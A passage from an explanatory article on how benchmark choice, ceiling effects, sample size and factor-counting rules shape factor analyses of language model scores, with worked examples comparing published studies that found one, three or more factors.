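# How benchmark choice, saturation and small samples shape factor analyses of language model scores

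## What is a factor analysis of language model scores?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it to study intelligence tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. Since 2023 researchers have applied the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers) as a test. A battery is the set of benchmarks that a researcher analyses together.

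Published studies report different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, reports five factors in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tests. All three applied exploratory factor analysis to ordinary benchmark scores. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models and tests. Some of the difference can also come from the procedure alone, because common rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers for the same table of scores.

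### From scores to correlations

The raw material is a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. This small one is invented, with scores in percent correct:

| Model | Arithmetic | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between the columns. Subtracting each column's average leaves deviations of −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 for arithmetic and −10, −20, 0, 20, 10 for science. Multiplying the two lists model by model and adding the products gives 800. The squared deviations in each column add up to 1,000, so the correlation between arithmetic and science is 800/1,000, or 0.80. The same steps give 0.80 for science with reading and 0.70 for arithmetic with reading.

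The first step is to calculate the correlation between the tests, which isn't affected by reading being easier than arithmetic in this table (an average of 60% against 40%). The correlation depends only on whether the same models score above average on both tests, so it needs scores that are spread out. Scores bunched near the bottom of the scale (a floor effect) or near the top (a ceiling effect) distort it.

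All three correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. People's scores on mental tests usually show the same pattern, with correlations averaging about 0.45 to 0.50. The average tends to be higher for language models.

### Eigenvalues and the first component share

If we rescale each column to have a variance of 1, the three benchmarks have a total variance of 3. Principal component analysis, an older and simpler method related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

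In the invented table, the eigenvalues are 2.53, 0.30 and 0.17, which add up to 3, the number of benchmarks. The first component share is the first eigenvalue divided by the number of benchmarks, which is 2.53/3, or 84%. A benchmark's loading on the first component is the correlation between its scores and that component. The loadings are 0.91 for arithmetic, 0.94 for science and 0.91 for reading, and their squares add up to the first eigenvalue, apart from rounding.

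Real batteries can give even more lopsided results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks and found a first eigenvalue of 4.50 out of 5, or 90% of the variance. The second was 0.35. Papers report loadings under different conventions, so comparing them directly can mislead. Krakauer's loadings are only 0.44 to 0.46 because they are the component's raw weights. Multiplying them by the square root of 4.50 gives correlations with the component of roughly 0.93 to 0.98.

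A short derivation shows where such large shares come from. Suppose that p tests all correlate with one another at the same value r. Each row of the correlation matrix then holds a single 1 and p − 1 copies of r. Give every test the same weight, and each row adds up to 1 + (p − 1)r. That number is the first eigenvalue whenever r is positive, and the remaining p − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. Hence

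first component share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests, for which the formula gives 9.03/12, or about 75%. Burnell and colleagues' data had an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tests, for which it gives 15.56/27, or about 58%. When correlations are unequal, as real ones always are, applying the formula to their average gives a lower limit on the share, because the best set of weights can do no worse than equal weights. This limit is often close to the true share. In the invented table, the average correlation is 0.77, for which the formula gives 84.4%, and the true share is 84.5%.

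The formula can also be used to calculate the average correlation from the first component's share. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how well models handle Danish, found that one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71. A large first-component share is therefore mostly the average correlation expressed on a different scale. As the number of tests grows, the share falls towards r, and for uncorrelated tests it is 1/p, or about 8% for 12 tests. The correlations need not come from a single factor, because several correlated factors can give the same share.

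### Components and factors

A principal component is a summary of the scores. A factor is a hypothesis about what produced them. The basic equation of factor analysis is

x = Lf + e.

For a single model, x is the list of its p benchmark scores, f is the list of its values on k factors (k < p), and L is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns. The last term, e, is the part of each score specific to that test, including both random error and lasting quirks such as an odd answer format. The e terms of different tests are uncorrelated, so the factors must account for all the correlation between test scores.

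With one factor and rescaled scores, the equation implies that the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. The correlations in the invented table are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70, which gives loadings of 0.84 for arithmetic, 0.96 for science and 0.84 for reading. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 70% for arithmetic, 91% for science and 70% for reading. The term e accounts for the rest. On average the factor accounts for 77% of the variance, compared with 84% for the first component of the same table.

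The gap arises because principal component analysis has no error term, e. Kearns shows that it amounts to the factor equation with e set to zero, apart from some restrictions on the weights, so it treats all variance as shared. If the wording of one benchmark's prompts lowers some models' scores, factor analysis can assign that effect to the benchmark's own error term, whereas principal component analysis has to include it in the components.

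Readers therefore need to know which quantity a published percentage measures. Ilić and Gignac report that their general factor, on which every test in the battery loads positively, accounts for 65.6% of the variance. For the same 12 tests, the equal-correlation formula gives a first component share of at least 75%. Part of the difference is variance specific to single tests, and part is variance captured by a second factor in their solution.

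### Rotation

A solution with two or more factors is not unique, because replacing L with LT and f with T⁻¹f, for any invertible k × k matrix T, leaves the product Lf unchanged. All these versions fit the data equally well, so researchers pick the one that is easiest to interpret, usually one in which each test loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. This step is called rotation. Orthogonal rotations, such as varimax, keep the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotations, such as oblimin, let them correlate.

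Burnell and colleagues used oblimin rotation and reported that varimax gave very similar results. The correlations between their three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

Rotation also changes how the variance is divided among the factors. By the formula above, the first component of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks must account for at least about 58% of the variance. After rotation, their largest factor accounts for 33% and the next for 31%. That 33% is a different quantity from the 75% that another paper might report for an unrotated first component. The tests' general tendency to rise and fall together is still present in the rotated solution, but some of it now appears as correlations between the factors.

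### Second-order and bifactor solutions

Researchers can also run a factor analysis on correlated factors. This gives a second-order solution, in which the tests load on several first-order factors and those factors load on a general factor. In a bifactor solution, each test loads directly on the general factor and may also load on one group factor, which only some of the tests share. In the standard bifactor solution, none of the factors correlate.

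A second-order solution is a restricted form of a bifactor solution. It treats each first-order factor as a multiple of the general factor plus a remainder, f = γg + δ. Substituting this into the equation for one test, x = λf + e, gives x = λγg + λδ + e, which has the form of a bifactor solution. In the second-order solution, however, every test in a group must split its loading between the general factor and the remainder in the same ratio. A bifactor solution drops that restriction, so it can fit the data more closely.

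For example, suppose three of six tests load at 0.8 on one factor, the other three load at 0.8 on a second, and the two factors correlate at 0.8. Tests in the same group then correlate at 0.64 and tests in different groups at 0.51. A model with a general factor on which all six tests load at 0.72, plus a group factor for each set of three with loadings of 0.36, gives the same correlations. One paper could therefore report two correlated factors and another a strong general factor with two weak group factors, and no quantity of scores on these six tests could show either to be wrong.

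### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

An exploratory analysis estimates every loading in L, and the researcher interprets the pattern afterwards. A confirmatory analysis uses a theory about which test measures what to fix some loadings at zero in advance, then checks whether the restricted solution can still reproduce the correlations. In practice, a study can use both. Ilić and Gignac began with a confirmatory solution based on a theory of human intelligence, could not get a sensible result from it, and turned to exploratory analysis before settling on another structure.

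Most papers report three fit measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the misfit of a solution with that of a baseline in which no tests correlate. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) makes the same comparison but penalizes complexity. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is best. The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of correlations to explain minus the number of free values used to explain them.

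Kearns cites conventions under which a solution is acceptable if CFI and TLI are at least 0.90 and RMSEA is at most 0.10, and excellent if CFI and TLI are at least 0.95 and RMSEA is at most 0.06. Ilić and Gignac used cutoffs of 0.95 for CFI and TLI and 0.08 for RMSEA, so a solution that is acceptable by the first standard can fail theirs.

A model can also fit well just because it has enough free parameters. The one-factor solution for the invented table matches all three correlations perfectly, but it uses three loadings to do so. That leaves no degrees of freedom, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the model is correct.

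The same problem appears at full scale. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of factor solution to more than 4,000 models' answers to questions sampled from six benchmarks. They also measured how well each solution predicted answers left out of the fitting, using AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Factor solution | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
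|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible solution fits best by RMSEA but makes nearly the worst predictions. Hardy and colleagues then shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture, and found that flexible solutions could still fit well. So a close fit doesn't show that the group factors correspond to the subjects named in the benchmarks' labels. Hardy and colleagues continued with the plain bifactor solution because of its combination of fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation.

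### Rules for counting factors

The number of factors in a published solution is partly the researcher's choice. The oldest common rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, on the reasoning that a factor should explain more variance than a single test does. In samples, this rule keeps too many factors. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, explain that even when tests are unrelated, chance correlations push about half of the sample eigenvalues above 1.

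Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates many random tables the same size as the real one but with no factors in them, and computes their eigenvalues. The researcher counts a factor if the largest real eigenvalue exceeds the average of the largest random ones or, under a stricter rule, their 95th percentile. The researcher then compares the second-largest eigenvalues in the same way, and so on, and stops counting at the first real eigenvalue that falls short.

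The Hull method goes by fit. Navarro-Gonzalez and Lorenzo-Seva, who wrote a program for it, describe the steps: fit a series of solutions with more and more factors, plot the fit of each against its degrees of freedom, and find the elbow in the upper edge of the plot, beyond which further factors improve the fit only slightly. Burnell and colleagues arrived at three factors this way. (Kearns describes them as having used parallel analysis, but their appendix reports the Hull method.)

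The rules for choosing the number of factors sometimes agree. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* applied both the Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis to several Scandinavian and English leaderboards, and the counts were close to one. But the rules can clearly disagree on questionnaires given to people. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Bangla-Translated Rotter's Internal-External Scale through classical test theory*, parallel analysis gave two factors and the Hull method gave one for the same answers.

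One cause is that the rules measure different things. *Risky Business*, a paper on the factor analysis of surveys, notes that eigenvalues reflect how much a factor explains, whereas tests of fit assess how closely a whole solution matches the data. A factor can therefore explain little and still be needed for a good fit. Parallel analysis, which uses eigenvalues, suggested one factor for Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, but a one-factor solution reached a TLI of only 0.814.

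A second cause is that the eigenvalues must add up to the number of tests, so a large first eigenvalue leaves little for the others. Lim and Jahng (2019), in *Determining the Number of Factors Using Parallel Analysis and Its Recent Variants*, explain that the random tables set too high a threshold from the second factor onwards, because they contain no large first factor to use up the variance. Language model scores are prone to this error because their average correlations are high. For example, two factors produced the correlations in the six-test battery, but its eigenvalues are 3.82, 0.74 and then four of 0.36. Because the second is below 1, both the Kaiser criterion and ordinary parallel analysis will return one factor, however many models are tested.

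The result also depends on the version of parallel analysis. The ordinary version uses the full correlation matrix, with a 1 for each test on the diagonal. Another uses a reduced matrix, which replaces each 1 with an estimate of the variance that the test shares with the rest. If the estimates are exact, the second eigenvalue of the six-test battery is 0.38 in the reduced matrix, and the threshold from random data falls towards zero as the number of models grows, so with enough models this version finds both factors. Simulation studies disagree about which version is better. *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* found the reduced version the most consistently accurate, while Lim and Jahng found the full version best in most conditions. Lim and Jahng advise treating any count as accurate to within one factor either way, and choosing among the candidates by whether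 they make sense.

The number of models also affects the count. For p unrelated tests and n models, random eigenvalues of the full matrix should fall between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))², according to Braeken and van Assen. With 27 tests and 29 models, the upper end is about 3.9, so a first factor would have to explain as much variance as nearly four tests to stand out from chance. The upper end falls to 1.57 with ten tests and 156 models, and to 1.14 with 19 tests and 4,395 models.

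With thousands of models, parallel analysis screens out almost nothing except noise, so even factors of very little importance survive it. In Kearns's five-factor solution, for example, the first factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the factors explain, the second for 16%, and the other three together for 12%. An analysis that finds five factors in thousands of models and another that finds one factor in 156 can therefore describe similar patterns, with one dominant factor and a small remainder.

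## Why did one early study find three factors and the next find one?

The first two factor analyses of language model scores, both from 2023, found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues reported three, while Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. Ilić then reworked the study with Gilles Gignac, and their 2024 version still has a strong general factor but adds a group factor. The two teams used different models, tests, rules for deciding how many factors to keep, and kinds of factor solution, so the counts of three and one aren't fully comparable.

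### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell and colleagues used published scores from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a collection of tasks ranging from grammar to school mathematics. They kept the 29 models that were missing scores on no more than two tasks. These models had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the models, and eight of the 29 had gone through instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text.

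The team used 27 of the 34 tasks in the HELM data. They dropped tasks with many missing scores, tasks with no clear cognitive basis and one of two near-identical question-answering tasks, because each extra task adds loadings to estimate. Even so, a three-factor solution for 27 tasks has 78 free loadings to estimate from 351 correlations, all computed from the same 29 models. To help name the factors, Burnell, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require.

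The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, but a few were negative. The lowest was −0.25, between IMDB (judging whether film reviews are favourable) and LSAT (questions from a law school entrance exam).

The correlations already show three groups. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlates at 0.97 with BBQ, a test for social bias. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, correlates at 0.97 with NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. ICE and The Pile, which both measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, correlate at 0.96. Correlations between groups are lower, at 0.72 for HellaSwag with ICE, 0.50 for GSM8K with HellaSwag and 0.30 for GSM8K with ICE.

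A plot of the eigenvalues suggested three or four factors, and the Hull method chose three. These are some of the loadings after oblimin rotation:

| Task | What the model does | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Summarizes news articles | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| HellaSwag | Picks a plausible continuation | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| NarrativeQA | Answers questions about stories | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
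| TwitterAAE | Predicts the text of tweets | −0.09 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The Pile | Predicts varied texts | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers questions that invite common errors | −0.15 | −0.06 | 1.03 |
| BBQ | Answers questions that can reveal bias | −0.02 | −0.06 | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | Solves school mathematics problems | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| CivilComments | Detects toxic comments | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
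| MMLU | Answers exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.64 |
| bAbI | Draws simple deductions | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Two loadings exceed 1. This can happen in an oblique solution, where the factors are correlated and each loading is a regression weight, not a correlation.

The factor names fit some tasks better than others. All four tasks that Burnell had labelled as language modelling load on the factor of that name. The reasoning factor is more mixed. It includes a toxicity test that Burnell had labelled as comprehension, and the two deductive tasks load on it only weakly. The team suggested that BBQ and TruthfulQA belong on this factor because a model has to work out the answer on the spot and resist a misleading one it has stored. A few models may also be shaping the factor, since two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT score 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while 23 of the 29 models score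 between −0.60 and −0.01.

Instruction tuning helps explain why language modelling forms a factor of its own. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). The lower language modelling scores make sense because tuning moves a model away from its original goal of predicting text. A set of benchmarks without text-prediction tasks could not have shown this split.

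Comprehension accounts for 33% of the variance, reasoning for 31% and language modelling for 17%, for a total of 82% before rounding. (The paper's table of shares numbers the factors without naming them, and its order differs from that of the loadings. The published loadings reproduce the shares only with the names given here.)

Despite that high total, the solution fits badly. Its CFI of 0.70, TLI of 0.61 and RMSEA of 0.26 are far outside even the looser of the usual limits. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from such a small sample. With almost as many tests as models, chance alone produces many correlations that three factors cannot reproduce. The poor fit could therefore mean that the sample is too noisy or that three factors are the wrong description.

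The team checked this result with a Bayesian factor analysis, chosen because it works better with small samples. This method estimates the number of factors along with the loadings and assigns each task to at most one factor. Three was again the most likely number, and the groups largely matched. The main exception was LSAT, which had loaded at only 0.46 on reasoning and which the Bayesian analysis left out of every factor. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on one estimation technique, but both analyses used the same 29 models, so a quirk of that sample would affect both.

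### One factor on a leaderboard

Ilić included far more models, all 1,232 listed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The battery began with 60 tests: the 57 subjects of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and the science questions of the ARC Challenge. Ilić removed tests on which too many models scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Of the 22 tests left, 19 came from MMLU.

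The remaining tests correlated at 0.84 on average. Three rules for choosing the number of factors gave one, while parallel analysis gave two. Ilić tried a two-factor solution but rejected it because the factors correlated at 0.80, only TruthfulQA loaded mainly on the second, and adding the second factor raised the explained variance only from 85.4% to 87%.

To replicate the result, Ilić analyzed 88 models on the ten tests of GLUE, an older set of language understanding tasks. The average correlation was again 0.84, and the single factor again accounted for 85% of the variance. The second match follows from the first, because by the equal-correlation formula an average of 0.84 gives a first component share of 85% for 22 tests and 86% for ten.

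Ilić also repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of ten tests, extracted a factor from each, and found that the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the total scores of two ten-test sets should correlate at 10r/(1 + 9r), which is 0.98 when r is 0.84. The check confirms that test scores rise and fall together, but it provides little evidence about whether smaller factors also exist.

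Ilić and Gignac returned to the leaderboard in March 2024, when it listed 3,862 models. Many were slight variations on one another, so they used clustering and their own judgement to cut the list by 85%, to 591. They also regrouped the questions into 12 longer tests, with a median length of 300 questions. Nine of the 12 still came from MMLU. The average correlation between the tests was 0.73.

This time Ilić and Gignac started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which arranges abilities in layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and general ability at the top. They predicted four broad abilities for language models: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. The scores did not yield an acceptable solution with these four abilities.

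The single factor that parallel analysis suggested fitted poorly too. A model with two correlated factors raised the TLI only from 0.814 to 0.870, and the factors correlated at 0.78. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model with three correlated residuals. It has a general factor for all 12 tests, which they named artificial general ability, and one group factor for the tests of reading, writing and domain knowledge.

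A correlated residual is an exception to the rule that the error terms of different tests are uncorrelated. It lets two tests share something that no factor in the solution covers, so it works like a small factor for that pair. Correlated residuals are common in this literature. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports one general factor on later leaderboard data, but in one of its analyses the single factor fitted well only after four rounds of adding correlated residuals.

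Adding the group factor and the three correlated residuals made the fit good by most standards, with a CFI of 0.984 and a TLI of 0.977. The RMSEA of 0.089 was still slightly above Ilić and Gignac's own limit of 0.08. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and the average loading on it is 0.81. Loadings of that size imply an average correlation of about 0.66. The observed average is 0.73, and the group factor and correlated residuals account for the difference of about 0.07.

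Reading and writing ability merged with domain knowledge, and the two are also closely related in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91. The absence of a separate reasoning factor is harder to interpret, because the battery had no good test of reasoning. Ilić and Gignac rate their measures of fluid reasoning as acceptable at best, and two of them consisted of mathematical problems.

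They also grant that a narrow battery may have inflated the general factor, but they point out that the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which are also alike in content, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The language model tests correlate more strongly partly because they measure more precisely. The six shortest of the 12 tests, which are less precise, correlated at 0.63.

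### Four differences between the studies

| | Burnell and colleagues | Ilić and Gignac |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 29, from 2020 to early 2023 | 591, listed by March 2024 |
| Tests | 27 tasks from HELM | 12 tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard |
| Tests drawn from MMLU | 1 | 9 |
| Average correlation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Counting rule | Hull method: 3 | Parallel analysis: 1 |
| Kind of solution | Three correlated factors | General factor, one group factor, three correlated residuals |
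| CFI | 0.70 | 0.984 |
| RMSEA | 0.26 | 0.089 |

The published counts include different things. Burnell and colleagues counted every factor in their solution. Ilić and Gignac's solution is usually remembered for its general factor, but it also contains a group factor, so Kearns describes it as a two-factor model. If we also count each correlated residual as a small factor shared by two tests, it has five sources of shared variance, compared with three in Burnell and colleagues' solution.

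The results also differed because the two studies used different kinds of factor solution. A bifactor solution includes a general factor by design, while a solution with three correlated factors does not include a separate one. Neither team could have reported the other's result without changing the form of its solution.

The rules for deciding how many factors to keep disagree. From the published loadings and factor correlations, we can calculate that Burnell and colleagues' three factors had sizes of about 15.8, 3.9 and 2.1 before rotation, in units where each test has a variance of 1. Random tables with 27 tests and 29 models have leading eigenvalues of about 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 on average. Variance specific to single tests would make the real eigenvalues slightly larger than the factor sizes, but probably not enough to bring the third above 2.6. Ordinary parallel analysis, which keeps factors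 whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data, would therefore probably have kept two.

Ilić and Gignac's data show the opposite effect. Neither one factor nor two correlated factors met their own standard of fit. The Hull method might still have stopped at one or two, since it is based on diminishing gains in fit and does not require a good fit, but a researcher who added factors until the TLI reached 0.95 would have needed at least three. Using a different rule could therefore have brought the two studies' counts together or even reversed their order.

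Some of the disagreement would remain whatever rule was used to choose the number of factors, because the abilities in the HELM table separate more clearly than those in the leaderboard table. Burnell and colleagues' factors, from the HELM table, correlate at 0.22 to 0.51, so a model's position on one only weakly predicts its position on another. When Ilić and Gignac extracted two correlated factors from the leaderboard table, the correlation between them was 0.78.

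The studies may have found different numbers of factors because they used different tests. MMLU is one of the 27 columns in Burnell and colleagues' table, and it loads on both comprehension (0.45) and reasoning (0.64). In Ilić and Gignac's table, MMLU questions fill three-quarters of the columns. If most of those columns draw on comprehension and reasoning in similar proportions, they will rank the models in nearly the same order, and no factor analysis could separate the two abilities. Their table also had no text-prediction tasks, so it could not have produced a language modelling factor.

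### A general factor inside the three

Three correlated factors can also have a general factor above them. Spearman worked out how to find its loadings when there are three variables. If A, B and C correlate only because each depends on one common factor, then

loading of A = √(r(A,B) × r(A,C) / r(B,C)).

Burnell and colleagues reported correlations of 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, and 0.22 between language modelling and reasoning. The formula then gives these second-order loadings:

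- comprehension: √(0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22) = 1.00
- reasoning: √(0.51 × 0.22 / 0.43) = 0.51
- language modelling: √(0.43 × 0.22 / 0.51) = 0.43

Multiplying the loadings of any two factors gives the original correlation between them. For reasoning and language modelling, for example, 0.51 × 0.43 = 0.22. The three factors are thus fully compatible with a general factor, which would account for almost all of the variance in comprehension, 26% in reasoning and 19% in language modelling.

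This compatibility isn't evidence that a general factor exists, because the calculation, like the one-factor solution for the invented table, has no degrees of freedom and succeeds whenever it yields possible values. The same limit applies to studies of people. *Sustainable intimate relationship beliefs in digital romantic media contexts*, a questionnaire study of Chinese students, reports identical misfit for three correlated factors and for a second-order solution (a chi-square of 118.46 on 51 degrees of freedom), and does not treat the second-order solution as support for a higher factor.

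A researcher can make the structure testable by adding a restriction. *Looking beyond seeing*, a study of visual-spatial ability, required two of its three factors to have equal variance left over after the general factor. This gained one degree of freedom, and the fit did not become significantly worse (p = 0.22). But such a test also tests the added restriction, and no existing theory provides a restriction for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling.

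The loadings of Burnell and colleagues' three factors on the general factor are also very uncertain. A loading above 1 is impossible here, and the loading for comprehension is already at that limit. If the correlation between language modelling and reasoning were 0.21 instead of 0.22, the loading for comprehension would be 1.02. With only 29 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53. At 0.53, the loadings would be much more even, at 0.64 for comprehension, 0.79 for reasoning and 0.67 for language modelling. If the correlation were negative, the formula would have no solution.

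Causes other than a general factor, such as model size, could produce similar correlations. The logarithm of model size correlates at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. If size were the only thing linking the three, comprehension would correlate at 0.36 with reasoning (observed 0.51) and 0.34 with language modelling (observed 0.43), and reasoning would correlate at 0.25 with language modelling (observed 0.22). Size could therefore account for a large part of what a general factor would explain.

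If taken at face value, the second-order loadings allow a closer comparison with Ilić and Gignac. Each task's loading on the general factor is the sum of three products, one for each factor: the task's loading on that factor multiplied by the factor's loading on the general factor. Calculated this way, the general factor accounts for about 48% of the variance across the 27 tasks, compared with 65.6% across Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests. By this measure, the studies differ in the strength of the general factor, which is a smaller difference than three factors against one.

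The tests that best measure the general factor also differ between the two studies. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the implied general loading is 0.95 for HellaSwag, 0.72 for MMLU and only 0.54 for GSM8K, so mathematics is a fairly weak indicator. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a mathematics test made up of MMLU algebra and statistics questions has the highest general loading of all 12 tests. The format may explain part of the difference, since GSM8K requires a worked-out answer and the MMLU questions offer four choices. The choice of models may also matter, because most of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models had almost the same reasoning score, which leaves little variation for a general factor to explain.

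## How does the choice of benchmarks change the factors?

Factor analysis can find only abilities that several tests in a battery measure, so the choice of benchmarks partly determines the factors. An ability measured by only one test cannot form a group factor. If a battery includes several near-copies of a test, they automatically form a group factor. Averaging tests into composites removes what is specific to each test and makes the general factor look stronger.

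### From one test to three

Suppose six tests all correlate with one another at 0.5 because each loads at 0.71 on a general factor. The general factor accounts for half of each test's variance, and the other half goes into the test's own error term, e. Suppose also that the sixth test measures coding, and that nearly all the variance in its error term reflects real coding skill. Factor analysis treats this skill like random noise because no other test in the battery measures it.

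We can now add two more coding tests, so similar to the first that the three correlate at 0.95. All three still correlate at 0.5 with the other five tests. The general factor explains only 0.50 of the 0.95, and the remaining 0.45 is explained by a group factor on which each coding test loads at 0.67. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.50 to 1.01, so the Kaiser criterion gives two factors instead of one, even though the models and their abilities haven't changed.

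With only two coding tests, the researcher could not determine each test's loading on the group factor. The leftover correlation of 0.45 gives only the product of the two loadings, so 0.67 × 0.67 and 0.70 × 0.64 fit equally well. Finding the individual loadings would require a third test or an extra assumption, such as equal loadings. Correlated residuals, which Ilić and Gignac used, are another way to handle such pairs.

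Principal component analysis has no error term, so a single unusual test can produce a component of its own. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) scored 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. When they repeated the analysis with principal components, several components each depended mainly on one task.

Maimon and colleagues also rated how much new information each task added to the battery. BLiMP (a grammar test), TruthfulQA and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) were among the most novel. They report that novel tasks sharpened the existing factors without creating new ones. A single task could hardly create a new factor on its own, however unusual the ability it measured.

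### The language modelling factor in HELM

The language modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found in the HELM data depends mainly on four of the 27 tasks. Three of them, ICE, The Pile and TwitterAAE, are text-prediction tasks that load on the factor at 0.88 or higher. HELM scores these three in bits per byte, the average amount of information that a model's predictions leave unexplained in each byte of text. The fourth, BLiMP, loads at 0.80, and no other task loads above 0.45.

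If HELM had included only one of the three text-prediction tasks, most of what sets text prediction apart would probably have ended up in that task's error term. The ability could still be real, since the link with instruction tuning suggests that models differ in how well they predict text, apart from how well they answer questions. But it appears as a separate factor because HELM measured it three times in nearly the same way. The loadings also cannot show how much of the factor is skill at predicting text and how much is a quirk of the bits-per-byte score.

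The same task can join a different factor when its neighbours change. These are the factors on which six tasks load most strongly in the two batteries:

| Task | Burnell and colleagues, 27 tasks | Maimon and colleagues, 44 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Language modelling (0.80) | Entailment and bias (0.57) |
| BBQ | Reasoning (1.01) | Entailment and bias (0.73) |
| GSM8K | Reasoning (0.96) | Specialized knowledge (0.46) |
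| XSUM | Comprehension (0.91) | Long documents (0.86) |
| HellaSwag | Comprehension (0.88) | General language understanding (0.79) |
| IMDB | Comprehension (0.84) | General language understanding (0.83) |

The larger battery has no bits-per-byte tasks. In it, BLiMP loads on a factor whose two strongest tasks are entailment tests, which ask whether one piece of text follows from another. Comprehension splits into a long-document factor and a general language factor because the larger battery has many tests of each kind. Eight tasks load strongly on the long-document factor, including two versions of HotpotQA, a question-answering set. Five of the nine strongest tasks on the general language factor come from GLUE. The two studies also used different models and rotations, so the choice of benchmarks may not explain every difference between their factors.

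Maimon and colleagues checked the stability of their solution by removing one task at a time, which rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. This is weak evidence about how the choice of benchmarks affects the factors, because similar tasks remain after each removal. For example, when one version of HotpotQA is removed, the other version and six more long-document tasks still define the same factor. Removing whole families of similar tasks would be a harder test.

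### What averaging removes

Researchers often average several tests into one score before they run a factor analysis. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on 67 creativity datasets and averaged the results into six composites: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humor. The first component had an eigenvalue of 4.89 and explained 81.5% of the variance, and no other eigenvalue exceeded 0.47. They concluded that language models have a general creativity factor.

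Suppose that all tests correlate at r. The average of m of them keeps the shared variance, r, but only 1/m of the specific variance, 1 − r. Two averages built from different tests then correlate at

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/m).

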